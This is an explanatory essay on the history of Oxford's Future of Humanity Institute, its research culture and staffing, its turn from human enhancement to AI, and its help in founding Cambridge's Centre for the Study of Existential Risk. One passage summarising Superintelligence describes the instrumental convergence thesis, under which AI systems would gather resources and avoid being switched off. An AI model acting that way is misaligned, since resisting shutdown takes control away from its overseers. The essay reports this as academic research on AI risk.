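# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute served as a model for later university centres on existential risk and AI governance

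## The Future of Humanity Institute and how it worked

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. It lasted almost nineteen years, until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and several other fields. Their best-known work was on existential risk, especially from advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential.

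Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy hosted FHI, employing its staff and administering its grants. FHI also belonged to the Oxford Martin School (at first the James Martin 21st Century School), a group of cross-faculty research institutes funded by Martin's gift.

Four younger organisations studied related questions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at the University of Cambridge in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also led from Cambridge, started in 2016 and studies the effects of AI. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in the late 2010s for global priorities research, academic work mainly in philosophy and economics on how to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in Oxford in 2017 as an FHI programme and became an independent organisation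 in 2021. It works on AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms under which people develop and use AI. The founders of all four could look to FHI's way of working, the Oxford model, in which a small interdisciplinary group inside a university is free to choose its questions, gets most of its money from outside donors and employs its staff on fixed-term contracts.

Most of the evidence about how FHI ran comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, and he calls his report an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), by the journalist Tom Ough, comes closer to an outside view because Ough spoke to critics as well as admirers. But it also largely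 lacks the philosophy faculty's side, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university sent Ough only the short statement it had already published.

### A three-year project

Bostrom, a Swede, had degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. Since the 1990s he had associated with transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans, and he was publishing on existential risk several years before FHI existed. By 2003 he held a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He learned through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and he made his case to the university's development office. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, though former staff still tell a story in which he won Martin over at a donors'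 dinner.

Martin's 2005 gift of more than £70 million was then the largest in Oxford's history. A small part went to FHI as seed funding, enough for a few people for three years. Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute started at all. Academic funders like a topic with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. But Martin already believed that the twenty-first century would make or break civilisation, and he spoke up for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. The other institutes in Martin's school dealt with specific problems, while FHI looked for long-term, overarching ones. The school's director, Ian Goldin, pressed all of them to explain how their research could change anything, and supported policy work when they had an answer.

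FHI was also lucky to have the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics as a neighbour. The centre, founded in 2003, shared offices with FHI in Littlegate House, and FHI grew up "inside and alongside" it, as Sandberg puts it. Anyone hoping to start a similar institute elsewhere would need substitutes for both the patron and the Uehiro Centre.

The early institute also had less freedom than its later reputation suggests. Bostrom had three salaried researchers, one of them Sandberg, who had impressed his interviewers partly because he could design websites. Their first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The group planned to deliver what the grant required and spend the rest of its time on the questions it cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books.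 Sandberg concedes that a fair share of this work may have served the grants more than the mission. Staff felt that they had to write papers other academics would recognise, and faculty members sat on the appointment panels, which narrowed the choice of recruits. The researchers gained real freedom to choose their topics later, with unrestricted funding, which a centre may spend on any work within its mission.

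### How members chose their questions

In April 2006, in the institute's first progress report, Bostrom described the research agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that the group would take up whichever questions were open to analysis and would, if answered, do most to help humanity find its way. Ten years later, FHI's website spelled out this rule as three tests: a question had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers had to have some idea of how to get an answer or at least a useful new insight.

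Neglect is on that list because one more researcher adds little to a crowded field but may add a great deal to an empty one. An important topic can therefore still be a poor choice. Sandberg recalls that researchers regularly discussed priorities and were willing to leave many worthy topics to other people or to the future. Effective altruism, a movement and research field that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, reinforced this habit. Toby Ord, an FHI researcher, was one of its founders, and the two groups exchanged ideas.

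Which topics count as important depends on one's ethics, and much of the ethics at FHI came from an argument Bostrom published in 2003. If civilisation survives and spreads, the future could contain enormously more people than are alive now. On a view that adds up well-being across everyone, each delay in reaching that future is a huge loss, but extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. This argument is one root of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A reader who rejects adding up well-being in this way, or who doubts that anyone can influence events so far off, could apply the same three tests and choose quite different topics.

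Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, has a different complaint about the choice of questions. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality, and that it is a mistake to study existential risks in separate categories such as AI, biological threats and climate change. She thinks researchers should instead study the actors, institutions and dynamics that raise the overall level of risk. According to Ough, people on FHI's side usually reply that studying these underlying causes is legitimate but unlikely to yield quick results, especially for a small institute. That reply relies on the third test, whether researchers have some idea how to proceed, and shows how strongly the test influenced FHI's choice of questions by favouring problems that a few clever people can work through on a whiteboard.

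A 2010 paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg is a good specimen of such a problem. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators were extremely unlikely to create anything that could destroy the Earth. The paper asks what such an estimate is worth, given that the argument behind it might contain an error. Write X for the disaster and A for the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

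$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

The published estimate covers only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that this is one in a billion and that one in a thousand arguments of this kind is flawed. The second term is then a thousandth of P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and it is below one in a billion only if that chance is below one in a million. So for very small risks, the risk from a possible mistake in the argument can far exceed the published estimate. Sandberg reports that the analysis exposed weaknesses in the earlier risk assessments and suggested how to make later ones more rigorous. The problem involves physics, probability and philosophy, and no department would have felt obliged to work on it.

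FHI's stated goals were broad enough that it could move between topics in this way, or drop one, without abandoning its mission. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" and mentioned technological change as the object of study. From 2008 on, its published goals referred only to big-picture questions or a flourishing future, without naming a field.

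### Protection, and what it cost

Bostrom wanted his researchers to have as few distractions as possible. They had no teaching duties, and over the years they felt less pressure to publish in traditional academic ways. He compared them to jewels for which he was making individual settings. Planning meetings were rare, and most meetings were for discussing ideas. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine version of Ough's story, quotes Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, as saying that the philosophy faculty's currency was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

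With so little formal coordination, staff relied heavily on whiteboards to know what their colleagues were working on. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg explains that a calculation on a wall in a shared room doesn't interrupt people the way meetings and emails do, and anyone walking past can see it, object to it or join in. He often found that a quick test calculation drew in others and sometimes led to a lasting collaboration. When the institute moved to larger rooms downstairs, he insisted on more whiteboards and got a room with boards spanning 200 degrees.

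These arrangements shifted administrative work onto the operations staff, so the researchers' freedom depended partly on unbudgeted overwork. Bostrom has praised one colleague for working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Carrick Flynn, who had worked in FHI's administration, confirmed that the figure was literal in the comments on *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), the Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the institute's final report. He called the sacrifices heroic but asked others not to repeat them, because they had harmed people's health, families and careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run FHI before going to Cambridge, agreed, and added that management had praised people for working absurd hours when it should have fixed a clearly dysfunctional situation. Both men were insiders with no obvious reason to exaggerate, and their testimony matters for anyone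 considering a similar design.

The short contracts had a more deliberate purpose. According to Sandberg, dismissing someone at Oxford is practically impossible, so a bad permanent appointment lasts for decades. A contract of two or three years let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. Sandberg thinks that "maybe about 30%" of those hired were offered an extension. If his recollection is roughly right, most people who came to FHI could expect to leave within a few years. He thought the contracts also had the useful side effect of putting off careerists and attracting people who wanted to do the work for its own sake.

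Richard Chappell, a philosopher, commented under Pablo's post that short contracts also put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who will rarely give up a tenured post for one. He added that being reluctant to risk a career does not make someone a careerist. Sandberg partly agrees, admitting in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that the rapid turnover was not great for people's careers and that it "really bit us" once FHI could no longer hire, after the faculty's freeze of 2020. University rules also made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines outside philosophy.

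Sandberg's main lesson from FHI's successes is that research needs stability, so that people can stay with a subject for years before it becomes fashionable. He does not quite reconcile this with the institute's short contracts, which gave most of the staff very little stability. Continuity seems to have come from a handful of people who stayed until the closure: Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and, from 2011, the engineer Eric Drexler. They preserved the institute's memory and its taste in problems while younger researchers came and went, so a centre that copied the short contracts without such a core would not have reproduced the way FHI worked.

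### From human enhancement to AI

Sandberg compares the way FHI usually handled a topic to a greenhouse. Members noticed an overlooked subject, explored it in a sheltered setting, showed that progress was possible, gathered a field around it and set research directions. Once the subject could continue without FHI, they let it go and moved on to the next one. He and Ough both illustrate this with the move from human enhancement to AI.

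In its first years, FHI's largest subject was the ethics of human enhancement, which means using drugs, devices or genetics to raise people's abilities above the normal range. The reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord published in 2006, was typical of this work. If someone says that raising average intelligence would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. A person who thinks both changes would be bad needs to explain why the present level is the best one. Without an explanation, the objection looks like mere attachment to the status quo.

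By 2010 the work on enhancement was winding down, although academics and the public were still keenly interested. Sandberg says this was because the debate had settled into fixed positions and because the likely effects of enhancement over the coming years looked small compared with those of AI and of global catastrophic risk, the risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. An ordinary research group with a long list of well-cited papers in a popular field would have had a strong incentive to continue.

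FHI's members had talked about the dangers of AI for years, and it was one of several subjects at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke. But it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That changed almost by accident after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew until it displaced the rest. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript among the participants. A study group discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical researchers on AI safety, and held further conferences in 2012 and 2013.

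The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller. Much of it rests on two claims that FHI researchers had worked out in papers. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decency. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give a system similar reasons to do certain things, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Together they imply that dangerous behaviour could be common unless designers take steps to prevent it. Many people who built AI systems doubted that this work was scientific, and FHI members responded by taking part in mainstream AI conferences and publishing there. They later concluded that a technical solution would not be enough if nobody could make developers adopt it, which led to the governance programme of 2017.

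The greenhouse picture fits FHI's history well up to the last step, "letting go", which was sometimes planned and sometimes only described that way afterwards. FHI mostly stopped working on human enhancement rather than handing it over to a new field, while Sandberg and colleagues at the Uehiro Centre continued. Research with the reinsurer Amlin on systemic risk in insurance was never a natural fit, and passed to a collaboration with an institute for economics in Oxford. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of jobs at risk from automation grew into a separate programme of the Martin School. The AI governance team left as a whole, and Sandberg says it did so to escape bureaucratic restrictions.

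How much credit FHI deserves for the resulting fields is even harder to judge. Sandberg himself writes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did most of the field-building. Ough's guess, which seems about right, is that AI governance would still have developed without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people.

### From four people to forty

*Superintelligence* brought larger donations with fewer conditions, and FHI grew quickly. Members could now set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy. One worked on biological threats and another on population ethics, the question of how to value futures that contain different numbers of people. A third, the Global Priorities Project, was a joint venture with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit. The governance programme became the largest team. Shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about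 40 staff, besides interns, summer fellows and visitors, and was running out of desk space.

FHI's most deliberate innovation of this period was the Research Scholars Programme of 2018, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. FHI had plenty of applicants, but Sandberg says they often seemed too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The programme was meant to develop the kind of researcher FHI was missing. In its launch notice, FHI offered around six two-year salaried posts, starting in October 2018, to people early in their careers, with training, support and much freedom to explore. It planned six to ten posts for the 2019 cohort. A parallel scheme funded doctoral students across Oxford, in subjects from law to zoology, whose research was close to FHI's.

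Research scholars were meant to learn FHI's way of thinking and, in many cases, take it elsewhere, whereas under the older contracts a departure usually meant that FHI had not offered an extension. Ten scholars left in the first group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, Carina Prunkl moved to a fellowship at the new Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI and Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at a research centre on emerging technology, while Cassidy Nelson stayed at FHI as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team.

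Growth also caused problems, because an informal structure that works for four people does not work for forty. Sandberg thinks that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its structure gracefully, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote Bostrom a letter, which he later showed to Ough, praising his intellectual leadership but telling him that he delegated badly and communicated too little with his staff. Cremer was harsher and called Bostrom's leadership autocratic. Defenders and critics agree that a great deal depended on Bostrom, who preferred to be left alone to think.

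### Advice for anyone starting another

Sandberg closed the final report with advice for people who want to start another FHI. They should put direct work on the important questions, and finding the best people and giving them what they need, far ahead of plans and hierarchy. They should tolerate eccentrics, shield them from the university's bureaucracy, and use short renewable contracts. They should value good ideas, intellectual honesty and curiosity about other disciplines, and care little about credentials or mainstream acceptance. Sandberg considered long-term funding with few restrictions on topic more valuable than a large sum. He also advised that administrators should understand the mission, and noticed that FHI's best administrators joined in the discussions and helped write papers.

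A good part of Sandberg's advice, though, is about what FHI got wrong. He recommends paying attention to institutional politics, finding friendly people who can translate between the institute and the rest of the university, and adding structure as the group grows. He says FHI neglected its relations with the faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, so even by his own account a faithful copy of FHI would be a bad idea.

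One of his colleagues, whom he quotes anonymously, doubts that the institute can be copied, saying "there's no cookie-cutter template for replicating FHI". On this view, FHI depended on a few rare people and a particular intellectual culture. Freedom from outside constraints helps such people once they are together but does not produce them, so a manager who rebuilt the organisational structure would be practising a cargo cult, imitating the form without what caused it. The colleague allows that FHI spread in two other ways. It showed that such an organisation could exist, and gave the subject legitimacy, ideas and results to build on. Its culture also spread, mainly through effective altruism and the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning that grew partly out of a blog FHI helped to start in 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement similarly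 lists among its main contributions showing that rigorous research on such questions was possible at all.

The "rare people" explanation is weak because it fits any outcome, since a new centre's success or failure can always be attributed to whether it had the right people. An online discussion in 2024 offered a somewhat more specific explanation. Soon after the closure, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the rationalist forum LessWrong, suggested a "spiritual successor" in *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* (2024). Someone who had spent time at FHI replied that Bostrom's taste in research problems had been extremely important, and that a successor should start by finding people who could fill that role.

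The same person compared FHI with Constellation, a workplace for AI safety researchers. If someone walked in with a model of how aliens might build advanced AI, the commenter wrote, people at Constellation would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work, while people at FHI would spend three hours at a whiteboard and somebody would volunteer to draft a paper. A Constellation regular objected, in the replies to *Express interest in an FHI of the West*, that the main difference was in the jobs, since most people at Constellation are employed to do something in particular, while FHI paid people to research whatever they chose. The first commenter agreed with much of this but thought that jobs mattered mainly because they shaped the culture.

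If that is right, the anonymous colleague separated structure from culture too sharply. Control over one's own time depends on contracts and funding, which another university can reproduce, and some of the culture may follow from that control. Taste in problems is much harder to write into a contract. The exchange is based on a few people's impressions, which nobody has tested.

### Copying, adapting and descending

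"FHI was the model for this centre" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The founders of a centre copy FHI when they knowingly adopt part of its design for the same reason FHI did. Good evidence of this would be a founder's own statement, or a feature so particular to FHI that coincidence is unlikely. A general resemblance is not enough, because short contracts are common wherever universities pay researchers out of grants, and many centres are described as interdisciplinary even though their founders had never heard of Bostrom.

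Later centres adapt FHI's model when they take something FHI did and change it to suit another host, discipline or purpose. A centre might keep the concern with human extinction but study it by other methods, or keep the donors and the freedom from teaching while trying to publish in the journals that FHI's staff learned to ignore. Sandberg would welcome such changes, because he suspects that FHI's weakness was a shared picture of the world that got too little challenge. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he hopes for more organisations "like FHI but not thinking alike", and names CSER among them.

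A body descends from FHI if its people or programmes came from there, whatever it looks like now. GovAI descends from FHI because it was once an FHI team, but it gave up one of the defining features of the Oxford model when it left Oxford. CSER descends from FHI through Ó hÉigeartaigh, its founding executive director. Sandberg writes that FHI was very successful at producing successors, but adds that many of them "are not FHI-like or have different goals". Descent is usually the easiest of the three to establish, because job titles and dates record it. That also makes it easy to mistake for the other two, when it may show only that in 2012 or 2017 there were very few places where anyone could have learned the subject.

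## How Oxford staff helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for both FHI and CSER between 2013 and 2015, and most of the detailed evidence about the practical side of CSER's founding comes from his posts, his CV and an interview with an FHI colleague. He had little reason to get dates or sums wrong, but he was judging the value of his own help. Three other people, none of whom worked at FHI, came up with the idea for the centre.

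### A taxi in Copenhagen

In 2011 Huw Price, who was Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy when CSER began, shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price asked Tallinn what he did these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard arguments about the risk from AI many times before. Tallinn said at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, that Price began to take them seriously only when he heard them from someone with a reputation for practical work in software.

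In a talk to AI researchers, Tallinn said he found Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008, met him in California in March 2009, and came away after four hours convinced that his argument about AI was strong. But hardly anyone influential was listening. Tallinn concluded that many people judge an argument by the reputation of whoever makes it, so he looked for more reputable backers for this one. He had read about one of its central ideas, that an AI might repeatedly improve itself, on Overcoming Bias, the blog that FHI helped to start in 2006. So FHI had probably influenced CSER's first donor indirectly, years before any FHI staff worked on the centre.

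Price then spoke to Martin Rees, an astronomer who was Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Rees was already concerned about catastrophic risks. According to CSER (2021), he had campaigned for nuclear disarmament as a student and taken part in the 1980s in the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the dangers of weapons. He had also long pressed Cambridge to engage with large questions of policy. His book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, came out in 2003, two years before FHI was founded. Price and Rees invited Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and the three met there and agreed to set up a centre.

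Their website went up in June 2012. The venture was then called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and it listed Bostrom as an external adviser. This connected FHI with the project early on, but the project had no staff or budget, so Bostrom may have done little more than lend his name. Rees had more influence on what the project covered. Tallinn was worried about AI, and Hebden reports that under Rees's influence the project quickly took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well.

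The founders had different aims for the centre. At an internal panel for its tenth anniversary, Tallinn said there had been three visions: a centre with strong links to the UK government, one that would give the topic more impact in the world, and one devoted to "hardcore" academic research. Only the third sounds much like FHI.

### A launch without a centre

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had proposed a new centre. The founders had standing, but no premises or long-term funding. Price, the philosopher, admitted in the announcement that some of the risks sounded like science fiction, but argued that it would be an additional danger if this kept people from investigating them seriously. He thought that Cambridge, as one of the world's oldest scientific universities, could make the subject respectable.

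The advisory board served the same purpose. By the following summer it included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that the founders had chosen extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Tallinn has joked that CSER's main contribution to the world was a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?"

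CSER had a distinguished board more than two years before it had a research team. FHI had started in almost the opposite way, with Bostrom, a handful of researchers and a list of odd questions, and its staff didn't care much what the rest of the university thought of them.

Price, Rees and Tallinn had full-time jobs, and the project moved slowly in its first months. One LessWrong reader wondered why the organisers did not put in their own money and time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied under his *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that they were doing so, but that Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre and Tallinn was already supporting several other organisations, including FHI. He added that a centre looks more reputable when respected academic funders pay for it than when its own organisers do. He also thought the founders should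 spend their time making connections that only they could make, and leave the bureaucracy to someone like him.

### The joint bids

Soon after the launch, Price asked FHI about applying together for academic grants to fund CSER's research and joint work by the two groups. In January 2013, about two months after Cambridge's announcement, they sent their first application to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research. The application, titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", sought funding for a sizeable programme over CSER's first five years.

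The bid's four lead investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on social choice, sustainability and what one generation owes to the next. The bid passed the first two rounds of assessment, and in the summer of 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to recruit a full research team the following spring. But the ERC turned it down in the final round.

Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the reviewers had ranked the proposal very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because the applicants wanted a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. A bid that autumn to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, also received a high ranking but no grant.

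The work outlined in CSER's large failed application would have cost around £5 million, according to notes published as *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). CSER would have employed a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. FHI had nine researchers on its payroll at the time. Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI, and he warned readers that he might have been inclined to ask FHI and CSER easy questions.

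The ERC did fund research on the subject. In August 2015, it gave Bostrom €2 million to look for a better rule than the precautionary principle for speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). One professor led the project, which built on established work in decision theory and risk assessment. The contrast fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation, although that is an applicant's interpretation of why a funder rejected a proposal.

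The rejection probably did much to make CSER a separate institution. If the bid had succeeded, the centre's first team would have spent five years on a programme that Bostrom helped to lead. Instead, CSER had to find other funding, and its main research project began in October 2015 with the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* grant. The grant went to Price at Cambridge, and Bostrom was one of the advisers.

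The work on the applications was still of some use. It brought in Dasgupta, who later chaired CSER's management committee, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to reuse the material. The centre seems to have done so, because it recruited its first researchers for a project with a similar title, "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk".

### One manager for two institutes

Ó hÉigeartaigh joined FHI in September 2011 to manage its programme on the impacts of future technology, and finished a doctorate on the evolution of genomes at Trinity College Dublin the next year. He writes in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he was in effect a deputy director, and that between 2011 and 2015 he increased FHI's staff from five to sixteen and more than doubled its budget. He therefore had recent experience of much of the work that CSER now needed done at Cambridge.

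Accounts differ slightly on when he started. Hebden says that CSER brought him on board in November 2012, while his CV dates his work on setting up the centre from 2013. He was probably helping informally, and with the ERC bid, before he had a title. In the summer of 2013 he became acting manager of CSER under the founders' guidance, a role he expected to hold for six to twelve months.

Tallinn funded this with a £60,000 seed donation to CSER. CSER used part of it to pay FHI for the hours Ó hÉigeartaigh no longer spent on FHI's business. FHI could then hire part-time staff to take over some of his duties and help with CSER. The rest paid for workshops, travel, the website and a little administrative help in Cambridge.

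For the first months he gave CSER about 30 per cent of his time. In April 2014 he was moving to 80 per cent, keeping one day a week at FHI, after CSER had found another £24,000 so that he could live in Cambridge. He became CSER's first executive director that October but kept his senior post at FHI until April 2015. Sandberg remembers him as the only person known to be able to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge, and calls him "instrumental" in establishing CSER.

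These were small sums. Beckstead records that one researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year with the bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration, so Tallinn's first gift would have paid for roughly one researcher for a year. Spending it on a manager who could apply for larger grants made more sense, but it also made CSER's prospects depend heavily on how well one person wrote applications.

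By the summer of 2013, CSER was hosted by Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). CRASSH provided logistical support, including a small part of an administrator's time, and another Cambridge body, the Centre for Science and Policy, offered to help with contacts in government. Although Price held a chair in philosophy, CSER joined a centre that already worked across disciplines rather than a philosophy faculty, as FHI had at Oxford.

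### What FHI hoped to gain

In his 2013 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI considered establishing CSER to be of the highest priority, and gave three reasons. FHI valued the research the new centre would do. It expected a high-profile centre in Cambridge to improve the reputation of the whole field. It also thought that "academic heavy-hitters like Rees and Price" could influence policy and public opinion.

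Only the first of these is about research, and none of them depends on CSER working the way FHI did. The other two concern things FHI found hard to get for itself, and by Sandberg's account it handled its relations with the rest of Oxford badly. A former president of the Royal Society could speak about human extinction without having to establish his credentials. FHI seems to have wanted an ally with different strengths, which would be more useful to it than a second FHI at Cambridge.

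Ó hÉigeartaigh's warm words were to be expected, since he worked for FHI and was addressing people whose support CSER wanted. But FHI also let its most experienced manager work at another university for four days a week, which is better evidence that it meant them. It did so despite its own shortages, which suggests that it was not thinking only of itself. In April 2014 it had two project managers, half an administrator and half a personal assistant to support sixteen researchers, associates and regular collaborators. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that this shortage was limiting the institute's output, including Bostrom's own. FHI had just found two very good candidates for a management post but had been able to hire only one. The project that paid Bostrom's salary was due to end in August 2015, and nobody had yet secured a replacement for it.

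The two centres cooperated, although they approached the same kinds of funders and wanted to hire similar people. Tallinn had originally hoped to use the old rivalry between Oxford and Cambridge to make both sides work harder on existential risk, but he found that the researchers had too strong a sense of community for this to work. When Beckstead asked what FHI would do with about £3 million, the first item on the list was a joint research programme with CSER, the Future of Life Institute in the United States, or both. In 2015, when both centres had posts to fill, CSER kept in close touch with FHI about recruitment.

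### From one manager to a research team

In the spring of 2014 CSER still had only three busy founders, one manager and some borrowed administrative time. A donor had promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, and with another £20,000 a year the centre could have employed a postdoctoral researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think one researcher would be enough to test the project well. He wanted a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs, and was preparing an application to a large foundation for £1.5 million.

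In the meantime, CSER had no researchers and mostly brought people together. The founders gave a public lecture in February 2014. The German government's scientific attaché had approached the centre in October 2013, which led to a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014 and then to two workshops on biotechnology and flu research. A monthly seminar began in early 2015 with a debate on experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that a year of such work in a single laboratory would, on average, cause at least 2,000 deaths, because an escaped virus could kill more than a billion people. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the studies, replied that the world needed the results to prepare for a natural pandemic.

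These events gave CSER something it needed to show funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university will fund a centre because its founders are famous. Hebden wrote in April 2015, nearly two and a half years after the launch, that the centre still did not exist as a physical place.

By then, however, grants and individual donors had provided enough money for three postdocs. CSER (2015) had advertised for up to four in March, and it hired three. One of them, Shahar Avin, had a background in the philosophy of science and joined from Google in September. In October the University of Cambridge (2015) announced four more posts at CSER, which by then was operating as an ordinary centre with a host, a director and paid staff.

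FHI gave CSER a manager and a good deal of advice, but hardly any of these researchers seem to have come through Oxford. In a discussion under *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that people at FHI had helped him to recruit, but that the ten strongest applicants had come in about equal numbers from the existential risk community, ordinary academic job listings and other specialist networks. He believed that everyone CSER had hired was new to existential risk, and he was pleased about it.

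### Did CSER copy FHI?

In April 2014, FHI listed among its recent achievements the creation of two "similar" centres, at Cambridge and at MIT, which it said its members and associates had "advised and supported". The MIT centre was probably the Future of Life Institute, which opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the next month, with Tallinn as one of its founders. For CSER, "advised and supported" if anything understates FHI's role, because someone on FHI's payroll did most of the daily work, but the description "similar" is more doubtful.

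CSER's founders made their main decisions before most of its links with FHI began. They had settled on the subject, the name, the university and the strategy of borrowing Cambridge's prestige before Price approached FHI about grants. The two centres shared a manager, Bostrom as an adviser, Tallinn as a donor and at least one large grant application, and CSER's name includes "existential risk", a term closely associated with FHI. This overlap could suggest that CSER copied FHI, but in their accounts of how CSER began, Price and Tallinn talk about the taxi and about Rees, and neither describes FHI as a model.

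CSER also had no one in Bostrom's position. FHI had grown up around the problems that interested Bostrom, whereas Price, CSER's academic director, called himself an enabler in an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. He described his work as "academic engineering", meaning building the communities of researchers that such problems would need, and stressed that he was not a specialist in any of the sciences CSER was concerned with. He therefore couldn't set the centre's questions as Bostrom had at FHI, and he might not have wanted to.

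FHI gave CSER practical help when the new centre was most likely to stall. CSER might have opened without it, since the founders were committed and Tallinn's money could have hired another manager. But in 2013 very few people knew both the subject and how to win grants for it, and a centre that exists only as a website and a list of eminent advisers can stay that way for a long time. The evidence is too thin to support even a guess, but without FHI's help, a later and less secure start seems more likely than no centre at all.

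Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes" that shared a core focus but took their own directions. This is a fair description of their later relationship, but it leaves out how much CSER relied on FHI until 2015.

The difference in outlook persisted in how CSER's own leaders defined existential risk. When Sergay asked what an existential risk was, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave essentially Bostrom's definition. Price, asked the same question, included anything that would end high-tech civilisation and send people back to "the dark ages", and did not say that the loss had to be permanent. Bostrom's definition excludes a collapse from which humanity eventually recovers.

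## How the two Cambridge centres changed the research agenda

Price thought that a collapse counts as an existential risk even if people later recover from it. That view makes the list of things worth studying much longer. It adds food supplies, ordinary epidemics and badly run governments, because any of them could help turn a local disaster into a global one. FHI gave such matters some attention, and Bostrom had co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers from nature, accidents and hostile acts. But as FHI grew, it devoted more and more of its effort to AI, and CSER hired people to work on much of the rest.

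CSER's *About us* lists its research areas as biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists members including an assistant professor who works on health security and the leader of a food security project. CSER has also held more than thirty workshops, on subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population.

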